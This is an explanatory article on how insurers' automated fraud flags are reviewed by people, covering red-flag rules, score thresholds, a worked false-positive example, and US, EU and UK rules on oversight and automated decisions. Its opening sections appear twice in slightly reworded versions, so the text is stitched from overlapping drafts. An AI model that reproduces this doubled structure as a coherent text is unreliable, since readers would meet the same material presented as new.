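# Human review of automated fraud flags in insurance

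## How a red flag becomes a human decision

Insurance fraud is deception aimed at getting money or cover out of an insurer. For example, a driver might claim for damage the car already had, a householder might add a television to the claim for a real burglary, or an applicant might leave out a conviction to get a lower price. Insurers receive far more claims and applications than their staff could examine closely, so many screen them with software that uses fixed rules, statistical models or both. A flag is an output that marks a claim or application for further attention. A human reviewer then decides what to do about it. The reviewer may be a claims handler, an underwriter (who decides whether to offer cover and at what price) or a specialist fraud investigator.

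Insurers publish little about how often their fraud flags are right, so some of the research on human review comes from card payments, public benefits and tax audits.

### Suspicion, evidence and proof

A fraud flag is usually based on one or more red flags. *Section 2698.30* of the California Code of Regulations defines these as facts, circumstances or events which, alone or together, support an inference that someone may have committed insurance fraud. The definition covers patterns and trends, facts about a particular claim, and the behaviour or history of the person who submits a claim or application. Because the facts only have to suggest that fraud may have happened, an honest claim can also raise a red flag, for example when someone happens to crash the same week they buy a policy.

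The same regulation defines a higher level, "reasonable belief", as a belief that fraud may have occurred or may be occurring, objectively justified by facts that someone can state and rational inferences from them. Under *Section 2698.37* of the Code, an insurer reports a case to the state once it has reasonable belief, and a red flag alone is not enough. The standard for establishing fraud is higher still. *WC SIU Guidelines and Protocols*, a California Department of Insurance manual on fraud in workers' compensation (insurance for injuries at work), requires four separate elements to be present.

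The amount of proof an insurer needs also depends on what it wants to do. According to the Insurance Fraud Register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?*, an insurer that wants to enter a name in the British industry's shared database has to show intentional dishonesty on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not). A criminal conviction requires considerably stronger proof.

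### A motor claim, from notification to verdict

The California Department of Insurance's *SIU Training Compliance*, a set of slides for insurers, works through one motor claim. A driver takes out a policy with liability and collision cover on 27 December 2022 and reports a single-vehicle accident five days later. The driver has taken the car home, where it remains because it is unsafe to drive.

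The slides don't mention software, but an insurer with automated screening would run its checks when the notification arrives. Fixed rules are the simplest source of flags. The detection system in *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) tests whether a claim comes within 30 days of the policy's start, whether it costs more than 1.2 times the average for the product, whether the customer has more than five missed or rejected payments, and whether more than four customer profiles share a postcode. Each test gives a value between 0 and 1 and the system averages them, so a claim that clearly fails one test and passes the rest gets 0.25. The claim on the five-day-old policy fails the first test. The postcode test treats each postcode as one household, but a British postcode usually covers several, so honest neighbours with the same insurer could trigger it.

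A trained model works from past cases with recorded outcomes. It gives each new case a fraud score, a number that is higher when the case looks more like past recorded fraud. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) writes the last step as a formula:

Flag = 1 if Score > φ, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ is a threshold that the insurer chooses. Lowering it catches more fraud and flags more honest people.

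Anomaly detection looks for claims that differ from most others, so it doesn't need a record of which past claims were fraudulent. However, many unusual claims are true. Network methods use information about who is involved in a claim. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) linked each claim to its policyholder, broker, damage expert and garage, then scored claims by how closely they connected to known fraud. An honest customer can therefore get a higher score for choosing a garage linked to past fraud.

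Document and image checks look for reused or altered material. The method in *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) targets splicing (pasting in part of another picture) and copy-move edits (duplicating an area of the same picture). It also targets cropping and contrast changes, which honest claimants often make. The need for such checks is growing. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that someone with no editing skill can now add realistic damage to a photo of an undamaged car. Verisk's *Detect the undetectable*, a vendor's sales page, puts suspicious metadata (hidden data on when and how someone took a picture) at 1% of claim images and duplicates across claims at 0.5%.

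A claims handler (an "adjuster" in American usage) usually triages the flagged claim next. *AI & Claims Investigations* (Lederer, 2025) describes a tool used at Davies, a firm that investigates for insurers. The tool analyses the claim, identifies red flags and passes a summary of the score to an adjuster or investigator. Adjusters can also get a recommendation on how to proceed. The handler might close the matter with a phone call or a request for a receipt. Otherwise the claim goes to the special investigation unit (SIU), the insurer's team for suspected fraud. Every insurer admitted to California has to maintain one (California Department of Insurance, 2019).

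Most fraud referrals come from people rather than software. In *The Keys to Unlocking SIUs Future Success* (2023), a Coalition Against Insurance Fraud survey of 93 American insurers, 83% reported that more than half of the referrals to their special investigation units (SIUs) came from manual or human processes. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026), a study with data from the large Norwegian insurer Fremtind, found that escalation at the company relied heavily on a few experienced handlers. A common complaint, made in PropertyCasualty360's *First notice of loss is where fraud hides* (2026), is that handlers usually refer claims too late. Goldar and colleagues built their model only on information available right after a claim was registered, so that claims could be reviewed before the insurer paid.

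In the Californian case, the SIU begins investigating, and a database search turns up an earlier accident. A neighbour says the damaged car had been standing there for two weeks. The policyholder stops cooperating and withdraws the claim after it reaches the SIU. The Department still counts all of these as red flags. Its examples of evidence for reasonable belief are doorbell-camera footage, scene photographs with metadata, pictures from a previous insurer that show the same damage, and a towing bill dated before the policy began. I think the common feature of this evidence is that it can tie the damage to a date.

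## How a red flag becomes a human decision

Insurance fraud is deceiving an insurer to get money or cover. For example, a driver might claim for damage the car already had, a householder might add a television to the list of items stolen in a real burglary, or an applicant might leave out a conviction to get a lower price. Insurers receive far more claims and applications than their staff could examine closely, so many screen them with software that uses fixed rules, statistical models or both. A flag is the output of a rule or model that marks a claim or application for further attention. A human reviewer then decides what to do about it. The reviewer may be a claims handler, an underwriter (who decides whether to offer cover and at what price) or a specialist fraud investigator.

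Insurers publish little about how often their flags are right, so some of the research on human review comes from card payments, public benefits and tax audits.

### Suspicion, evidence and proof

A flag is usually based on one or more red flags. *Section 2698.30* of the California Code of Regulations defines these as facts, circumstances or events which, alone or together, support an inference that someone may have committed insurance fraud. They include patterns and trends, facts about a particular claim, and the behaviour or history of the person who submits a claim or application. This is a low bar, because the facts only have to support an inference that fraud may have happened, and they can have an innocent explanation, as when an honest customer buys a policy and crashes the same week.

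The same regulation defines a higher level, "reasonable belief", as a belief that fraud may have occurred that is objectively justified by facts someone can state and rational inferences from them. Under *Section 2698.37* of the Code, an insurer must report a case to the state when it has a reasonable belief, but not on the basis of a red flag alone. Establishing fraud requires more than reasonable belief. The California Department of Insurance's *WC SIU Guidelines and Protocols*, a manual on fraud in workers' compensation (insurance for injuries at work), requires four separate elements.

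How much proof an insurer needs also depends on what it wants to do. According to the Insurance Fraud Register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?*, an insurer must show intentional dishonesty on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) before adding a name to the British industry's shared database. A criminal conviction requires considerably stronger proof.

### A motor claim, from notification to verdict

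The California Department of Insurance's *SIU Training Compliance*, a set of slides for insurers, works through one motor claim. A driver takes out a policy with liability and collision cover on 27 December 2022 and reports a single-vehicle accident five days later. The driver has taken the car home and left it there because it is not safe to drive.

The slides don't mention software, but an insurer with automated screening would run its checks when the notification arrives. Fixed rules are the simplest source of flags. The detection system in *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) tests whether a claim comes within 30 days of the policy's start, whether it costs more than 1.2 times the average for the product, whether the customer has more than five missed or rejected payments, and whether more than four customer profiles share a postcode. Each test gives a value between 0 and 1 and the system averages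 them, so a claim that clearly fails one test and passes the rest gets 0.25. The claim on the five-day-old policy fails the first test. The postcode test treats each postcode as one household, but a British postcode usually covers several, so honest neighbours with the same insurer could trigger it.

A trained model works from past cases with recorded outcomes. It gives each new case a fraud score, a number that is higher when the case looks more like past recorded fraud. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) writes the last step as a formula:

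Flag = 1 if Score > φ, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ is a threshold that the insurer chooses. Lowering it catches more fraud and flags more honest people.

Anomaly detection flags claims that differ from most others. It needs no recorded outcomes, but many unusual claims are true. Network methods use information about who is involved in a claim. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) linked each claim to its policyholder, broker, damage expert and garage, then scored claims by how closely they connected to known fraud. An honest customer can get a higher score by choosing a garage linked to known fraud.

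Document and image checks look for reused or altered material. The method in *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) targets splicing (pasting in part of another picture) and copy-move edits (copying one area of a picture onto another). It also targets cropping and contrast changes, which honest claimants make too. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that someone with no editing skill can now add realistic damage to a photo of an undamaged car. According to Verisk's *Detect the undetectable*, a vendor's sales page, one claim image in 100 has suspicious metadata (hidden data on when and how the picture was taken), and five in 1,000 are duplicates across claims.

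A claims handler (an "adjuster" in American usage) usually triages the flagged claim next. *AI & Claims Investigations* (Lederer, 2025) describes this process at Davies, a firm that investigates for insurers. A tool analyses the claim, identifies red flags and sends a summary of the score to an adjuster or investigator. Adjusters can also get a recommendation on how to proceed. The handler might close the matter with a phone call or a request for a receipt. Otherwise the claim goes to the special investigation unit (SIU), the insurer's team for suspected fraud. Every insurer admitted to California must maintain an SIU (California Department of Insurance, 2019).

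Many referrals never involve software. In the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's survey of 93 American insurers, *The Keys to Unlocking SIUs Future Success* (2023), 83% reported that more than half of their SIU referrals came from manual or human processes. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026), which used data from the large Norwegian insurer Fremtind, likewise found that escalation there relied heavily on a few experienced handlers. PropertyCasualty360's *First notice of loss is where fraud hides* (2026) argues that waiting for a handler to notice something usually means acting too late. Goldar and colleagues built their model only on information available right after registration, so that review could take place before the insurer paid.

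In the Californian case, the SIU then investigates. A database search finds an earlier accident, and a neighbour states that the car had been standing there damaged for two weeks. The policyholder stops cooperating and withdraws the claim after it reaches the SIU. The Department still counts all of these as red flags. For reasonable belief, it points to evidence that can link the damage to a date, such as doorbell-camera footage, scene photographs with metadata, a previous insurer's pictures of the same damage, and a towing bill dated before the policy began. The sample form for reporting the case does include the neighbour's statement as evidence, supported by the camera footage.

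Finally, the reviewer records a verdict on the flag: cleared, unresolved or fraud supported. Fremtind's investigations end in much the same way. Staff dismiss the suspicion, still suspect fraud but lack enough evidence for a police report, or have enough evidence to go to the police. The second outcome is common. The Norwegian data contain 1,582 claims that Fremtind concluded were fraud and 1,800 that it closed for insufficient evidence, although its specialists had found indicators of fraud.

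Refusing to pay is a separate decision. A further 148 claims in the same data led to a report for suspected money laundering, and Fremtind rejected all of them, including those where it had closed the fraud investigation for lack of evidence. In one case, a customer claimed about $90,000 for a burglary. The damage to the door did not look like forced entry, the same items had appeared in an earlier theft report, several were on sale online, and a locksmith concluded that someone had faked the break-in. Fremtind refused the claim and reported the customer to the police. Judging by public court records, none of the 148 claims has led to a prosecution for money laundering.

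Most claims are never investigated. Fremtind settles 99.9% of its claims without an investigation. In the data of Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, fewer than 1% of claims a year were formally investigated, and fewer than half of those investigations ended in a finding of fraud.

### An application for cover

An underwriting alert is a flag on an application for cover, usually for a suspected misstatement or a false identity. Suppose a driver applies for motor insurance with a certificate for three years' no-claims discount (a price reduction for years without a claim). If the certificate triggers an alert, it goes to an underwriter, who can ask the previous insurer whether the certificate is genuine.

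The insurer esure made that check in *DRN 5655707*, a case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints from customers of British financial firms. The previous insurer confirmed that it had issued a certificate, but the legitimate version showed one year, not three. esure recorded a marker against the customer with CIFAS, which runs a national fraud database, and he complained. As well as establishing that the document was false, esure had to decide whether the customer had bought the policy himself or co-operated in the purchase. The Ombudsman's investigator thought it reasonable to conclude that he had done one or the other.

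An application carries different stakes from a claim, in which the customer reports a loss and the dispute is over a particular sum. An applicant has lost nothing yet, and the insurer can refuse cover, charge more, or accept the application and cancel later if it discovers a misstatement. Later cancellation can be the worst of these outcomes for the customer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5516395*, Admiral found that a customer had not disclosed a motoring conviction. It voided her policy (treated it as if it had never existed), kept the premium and put her details on the CIFAS register. She said she then had difficulty getting other financial products and that nobody had told her about the entry.

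### How many flags are wrong

A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 3% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,340 | 95,660 | 100,000 |

The model produces 2,940 false positives, which are flags on honest cases. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, is 1,400 out of 4,340, or about 32%. Roughly two in three flags fall on honest customers, even though the model flags only 3% of honest customers, because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

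The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the model flags, which is 3% in the example above. The share of flags that are wrong is 68%. Industry sources often use "false positives" for either figure. *How analytics reduces claims fraud and leakage in insurance*, a blog post by the vendor Perceptive Analytics, claims that layered analytics cut false positives "from 70% down to 10%" but doesn't state what the percentages are out of. If they are shares of flags, precision rose from 30% to 90%. If they are false positive rates, the insurer used to flag 70% of its honest customers, which is hard to believe. Even the improved 10% rate would produce 9,800 false flags in the example above.

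Precision also depends on how common fraud is, which nobody knows well. The Coalition cites an industry estimate that around 10% of claims are potentially fraudulent. *AI helps Discovery Life thwart fraudulent claims* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the South African insurer Discovery Life puts fraud at less than 0.5% of its claims. If the same model still caught 70% of fraudulent claims and flagged 3% of honest ones, its precision would be about 72% at the first figure and about 10% at the second.

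The 4,340 flags amount to 4.3% of claims, within the 2–6% that Fremtind considers realistic for its review capacity. Only about one claim in a thousand reaches a formal investigation there, so at that volume handlers would have to resolve nearly all flags themselves after a fairly short look.

### What each mistake costs

A false positive that a handler clears in ten minutes does the customer very little harm. The harm grows the further the case goes, because payment is delayed and the questions become intrusive. Discovery Life may send someone to visit the claimant or check with the claimant's doctors. In the burglary case, Fremtind wanted to contact the customer's friends and relatives about gifts he said he had received, and compared the household's spending with tax and debt records. That customer's story had many holes, but an honest person without receipts could face the same treatment.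 *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) counts lost customer satisfaction among the costs of investigating, alongside staff time.

If the reviewer upholds a mistaken flag, the insurer may refuse a valid claim or record an honest person as a fraudster. An entry in the Insurance Fraud Register lasts five years and makes insurance harder to buy or renew, and it may affect loans and mortgages. The Register describes itself as part of an investigation and not as an automated decision tool, but each insurer chooses how to use the entries. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* lists closed bank accounts, failed attempts to open new ones and rejected mortgage applications as effects of mistaken markers in general. One man told esure that he had lost a job opportunity because of its marker, according to the Service's *DRN-5804162*.

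Other customers pay for missed fraud through their premiums. The Register put undetected fraud in Britain at £2.1 billion a year and the cost to each honest customer at £50 per policy, though its figures are undated and now old. Some fraud is also dangerous, because "crash for cash" gangs stage real collisions on public roads. But nobody complains about a missed fraud, and an insurer can establish fraud with high certainty only by investigating, as Revelas and colleagues point out. Unless a handler happens to notice something, the 600 missed claims in the example are recorded as paid and closed, along with the 95,060 honest ones.

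## What laws and supervisors require of review

Neither American nor European law has a general rule that a person must check every fraud flag. Laws on how insurers treat claimants and applicants apply whether a person or a program made the decision, and supervisors have added guidance on how to control the program. In the United States, each state regulates insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' chief insurance regulators, writes model texts that have no force until a state adopts them.

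### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC's main text on AI is a model bulletin from December 2023, which a state regulator can issue as a notice to every insurer it licenses. An autumn 2026 overview on Mondaq reports that roughly half the states have adopted it.

Much of the bulletin restates law that binds insurers with or without it. NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that statutes on unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement apply whatever tools they use, and that their decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that refuses an honest burglary claim because of a high fraud score is in much the same legal position as one that refuses it because of a handler's hunch.

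Regulators now expect every insurer to maintain a written programme for the responsible use of AI. The programme should cover fraud detection, among other uses, and senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for the programme. The insurer decides how strict its controls should be based on the decision at stake, the possible harm to consumers, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on outside data and models.

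Under the bulletin, human involvement can justify lighter controls. For example, an insurer might test its fraud model less often because a handler looks at every flag. That is reasonable only if the handler would catch the model's mistakes, and the bulletin has no test for whether handlers do. It also doesn't require human review of any decision.

The definition of harm is fairly narrow. An "adverse consumer outcome" is a decision that hurts the consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, and the degree of potential harm is how severe the economic impact could be. A needless but lawful investigation that delays a claim by a month and involves questioning the neighbours might not count.

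Insurers can't pass responsibility to a vendor. The NAIC expects them to check that decisions based on a vendor's system will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Where possible, their contracts should give them audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The NAIC is also working on a framework for supervising vendors of data and models, including those used in fraud detection. A model law could follow in 2026 or 2027, according to Mondaq.

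During an investigation, a regulator can ask for the written programme, an inventory of models, their data sources, test results, and the insurer's thresholds, which for a fraud model would include the score above which a claim is flagged. But the bulletin ends by stating that it doesn't prescribe specific practices or documents, and that insurers may show compliance with the law by other means. Examiners will ask about the bulletin's expectations, but an insurer breaks the law only if it violates one of the underlying statutes or a rule of its own state.

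### What examiners ask about reviewers

The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement gives examiners a set of optional questionnaires for checking how insurers use AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that regulators changed its name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it isn't a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. An insurer's duty to answer comes from the state's existing examination powers.

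The August 2026 meeting papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contain the full text of version 5.0, which has four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What it could reveal about fraud flags |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models by area of business, and a model inventory | How many models it uses for fraud, waste and abuse, which have their own row |
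| B | Its written AI programme, as a narrative or a checklist | Whether a person is in the loop, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system |
| C | Details of each high-risk model | The model's version, purpose, limitations, testing and role in decisions |
| D | The data its models use | Whether inputs include location, crime statistics, social media or voice analysis |

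Examiners may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or the risk is low. Under version 7.0, Exhibit D covers only data for high-risk models.

Twelve states have piloted the Supplement: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot began in March 2026, and regulators planned to continue it through September. Some states used the questions in an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. According to the working timeline in NAIC (2026), states remained free to take other action on AI during the pilot.

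The questions about human oversight became more demanding with each draft. An early version, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, mentioned human-in-the-loop supervision in the introduction to its governance checklist but had no questions about it. Version 5.0 included a question about whether there was a human in the loop for systems that directly affect consumers. An insurer could truthfully answer yes even if a handler clicked "agree" on every flag.

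Version 7.0, which the working group circulated in November 2026, goes further. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it asks regulators to consider:

- whether reviewers have genuine authority to overturn a decision, change it or pass it to someone more senior, and whether records show that they use it;
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the tool performs;
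- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that it works through measures such as override and escalation rates.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on what the software and the office rules allow. A handler who can mark a flag as cleared but needs a manager's signature to release the payment has less authority than the job description suggests. Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best told the working group in August that, where the output matters, a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a result. He also suggested asking insurers for an example in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process, according to NAIC's minutes. His presentation has no legal force, but an insurer with no such example after thousands of flags would need to explain why.

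The override rate is the share of system recommendations that reviewers reverse. The hypothetical insurer's model flagged 4,340 claims, of which 2,940 were honest. If its reviewers judged every flag correctly, they would clear about 68% of them. If they cleared only 5%, or 217 flags, they would uphold at least 2,723 flags on honest customers. But a high override rate doesn't prove that review is good, because reviewers might clear flags to empty the queue.

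The insurer also has to decide what counts as an override. If the system recommends only a closer look, a handler who looks closely and then clears the claim has followed the recommendation. Paying a claim that the system recommended referring to the SIU is clearly an override. Two insurers with identical reviewers could report very different override rates because their systems' recommendations are worded differently.

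Questions throughout the exhibits come with requests for supporting documents, so examiners can check management's account of its own controls. But the working group declined to add the formal evidentiary frameworks that several commenters had proposed. According to Legal 500, existing NAIC handbooks guide examiners on when an answer is enough and when they need corroboration.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting, a target already recorded in NAIC committee minutes from August. The meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November 2026 (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026). Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as a plan, so it is safest to treat version 7.0 as a draft until the NAIC publishes a record of the vote.

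### Flags that may fall outside the questions

Version 7.0 lets regulators exclude generalised linear models (GLMs), rule-based systems, deterministic algorithms and fixed mathematical formulas from the entire Supplement. GLMs are standard statistical formulas that combine weighted inputs into a prediction. Version 6.0 let regulators exclude only GLMs, and only from Exhibits B to D.

This could exclude a lot of fraud screening. The rules that flag a claim within 30 days of a policy's start and a postcode with more than four customer profiles are both fixed rules. A fraud score from logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, is a generalised linear model (GLM).

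Legal 500 reports that such models were excluded on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. That makes sense for a pricing formula, which many insurers have to file with the state, but much less sense for a fraud rule, because a rate filing explains what customers pay, not why the insurer investigates some of them. Industry groups had suggested basing the exclusion on whether a model is static and transparent. A fraud rule might pass that test and still be unfair, as with the postcode rule, which is easy to understand but flags honest neighbours.

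Regulators don't have to apply the exclusion. Industry groups asked for an automatic one but didn't get it, and the Supplement treats model type as only one factor in deciding whether to look deeper. A regulator worried about claims handling could still ask about every red-flag rule.

Examiners might also overlook a fraud model because of how the insurer classifies it. In version 5.0, NAIC distinguishes between systems that "support" a decision by providing information, systems that "augment" it by suggesting an answer or advising a person, and systems that "automate" it without human intervention. Only augmenting and automating systems can have a "direct consumer impact". An insurer could argue that a bare fraud score merely supports the handler. That argument fails if the screen adds "refer to SIU", because the system is then suggesting an action. In practice, a score of 0.97 in red type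 probably influences the handler about as much as those words would, so examiners looking into fraud flags should ask about scores as well as recommendations.

### California and Colorado

California's binding regulations on special investigative units (SIUs) concern people more than software. Claims handlers and underwriters must identify suspected fraud as part of their regular duties and refer it to the SIU. The SIU must give them written procedures for doing so, including red flags to check claims and applications against. New employees must receive anti-fraud orientation within 90 days of starting, and staff who handle claims or applications need further training every year.

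The regulations also set out what an investigation involves: a thorough analysis of the file, interviews with potential witnesses, searches of industry databases, preservation of evidence and a written summary. The same steps apply when software raised the flag. Under Section 1872.4 of the state's Insurance Code, an insurer must report a claim to the Department of Insurance within 60 days of determining that the claim appears fraudulent.

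California's claims regulations also protect claimants by generally requiring an insurer to accept or deny a claim within 40 days of receiving proof of it. The insurer gets 80 days if it has a reasonable basis for believing the claim is fraudulent, supported by specific information that the Department can review. A fraud score alone would probably not be enough, since it doesn't identify anything about the claim that points to fraud. The reviewer would have to find specific evidence, such as the towing bill dated before the policy began.

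California may add its own rules on AI. NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* describes a survey on responsible use and a public workshop due on 15 December 2026, both meant to inform future policy.

Colorado has gone further than other states in regulating outcomes. SB 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms and models based on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. The law covers claims management as well as underwriting and pricing, so it can apply to a fraud model that uses customer data bought from outside. It may not apply to a model that uses only the insurer's own claims records, although ordinary laws on unfair discrimination still do.

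Mondaq describes Colorado as the only state that has imposed new requirements through legislation. Some of the rules implementing SB 21-169 already exist, although Mondaq describes them as still to come. The state's Division of Insurance has had a governance regulation for life insurers since 2023 and has since extended it to private motor and health insurance. It also published a draft testing rule that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses and compare outcomes.

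Colorado's SB 26-189 includes a right to human review, but it is doubtful that a policyholder could use it to challenge an insurer's fraud flag. The state's earlier general AI law, SB 24-205, treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to SB 21-169 and its rules. It also excluded most anti-fraud technology from its high-risk category unless the technology was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one on insurance. If SB 26-189 treats insurers the same way, a customer with a flagged claim would have to rely on insurance law. Even if the right to human review applied, it would add little where a handler already makes the decision, unless the law also required the handler to be competent and free to disagree with the flag.

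### Why the EU's AI Act mostly misses fraud detection

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its duties to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list includes AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't include motor or household insurance, or the handling of private insurance claims, so it doesn't cover a model that scores car accident claims for fraud.

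Annex III of the Act makes systems that assess people's creditworthiness high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", but its entry on life and health insurance has no such exception. A life insurer whose model checks applications for undeclared smoking can still argue that the model detects fraud and doesn't assess risk, provided the result only leads an underwriter to ask for a medical report. The argument is much weaker if the result raises the premium. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the insurer some support because it excludes systems that Union law provides for to detect fraud in financial services. But a recital helps to interpret the law and can't override it.

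A company that uses a system classified as high-risk must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or reverse a result. Version 7.0 of the NAIC's Supplement covers much the same concerns, but in Europe they will be legal duties. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

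Simple red-flag rules are outside the Act, even in life and health insurance. Under Recital 12, the definition of AI excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules written solely by people. The oldest and simplest flags can therefore go unexamined under both the Act and version 7.0.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, addressed part of this gap in August 2025 with an opinion on AI governance. The opinion covers insurers' AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including most fraud models. EIOPA expects insurers to deal with fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanation and human oversight in proportion to the risk. The opinion, addressed to supervisors, interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it affects insurers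 mainly through the questions their supervisors ask.

### When a human decision counts as automated

Data protection law covers fixed rules as well as trained models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an insurer relies on the contract or consent exception, the customer can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

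If software refuses a claim with no one involved, Article 22 clearly matters. If software flags the claim and a handler refuses it after an investigation, the insurer can normally say that a person decided. That is harder to say when a handler signs off a refusal that the software's score has effectively settled.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have been fully answerable to her, since the agency would say it hadn't decided and the bank might not know how the score was calculated.

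The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells fraud scores to insurers. If handlers refuse nearly every claim above a certain score, the score itself may legally count as the decision, even if a person signs off on each refusal. When an insurer uses its own model, the gap that worried the Court is smaller because the customer is dealing with a single company. Relying on reviewers who almost never disagree with the model would still be risky. Using a fraud score only to start a proper investigation is less risky, since the result depends on what the investigator finds.

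In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret against her rights.

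Explaining a decision is harder in fraud detection than in credit scoring, because an insurer that discloses exactly which facts triggered a flag also tells dishonest customers what to avoid. Under the judgment, the insurer can't settle that conflict alone, at least where the decision counts as automated in law. The insurer can explain a particular result only if it kept the inputs and the version of the model that produced it.

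Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far profiling (automated evaluation of personal characteristics) led to the decision. The Act loosens the restrictions on automated decisions, keeping them mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. But companies have to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

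For a motor insurer, much therefore depends on whether the claims handler's involvement is "meaningful". It is if the handler reads the file, phones the garage and has the authority to pay the claim, but probably not if the handler has thirty seconds and sees only the fraud score. In either case, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules require British insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably.

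The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that human oversight can create false confidence. Companies and the people affected may both assume that a system will perform reliably because someone oversees it. The paper doesn't bind insurers, but its warning applies to any rule that requires only that a reviewer be present.

### Flexible principles or mandatory tests

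Insurers generally prefer principles to detailed rules. A small insurer with five fixed rules and a large one with a network model don't need the same controls, and a rule written for today's models may not suit later ones. Detailed questionnaires also take time to answer. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the Supplement before the pilot began. In a comment letter on version 2.0, one respondent suggested that NAIC's privacy working group might be a better place for the questions about data.

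Insurers have won some of these arguments. Version 7.0 no longer includes a question, opposed by industry groups, about testing for "proxy relationships", where a seemingly neutral input such as a postcode stands in for something like race. The groups failed to limit "adverse consumer impact" to impacts that break regulatory standards, and they worry that lawful decisions such as non-renewals could now count, according to Legal 500. The broader wording helps customers wrongly flagged for fraud, since it might cover harm from a lawful investigation.

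The Center for Economic Justice, an American consumer group, argued during the drafting of the Model Bulletin that insurers should have to test outcomes for unfair discrimination, not just describe their governance processes. An insurer could have a written programme, a committee, trained reviewers and a complete inventory, and its fraud model could still flag honest customers in one district three times as often as elsewhere. These measures wouldn't reveal the disparity unless someone compared the districts.

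The disagreement is largely about whether good procedures reliably produce fair results. Little evidence exists to settle it, partly because so few regulators require insurers to measure the results. Insurers often don't record race, so to test for bias they would have to estimate it, as in Colorado's draft rule, and some estimates would be wrong. Fraud flags are also harder to test than pricing, because an insurer knows what it charged every customer but doesn't know which customers were honest.

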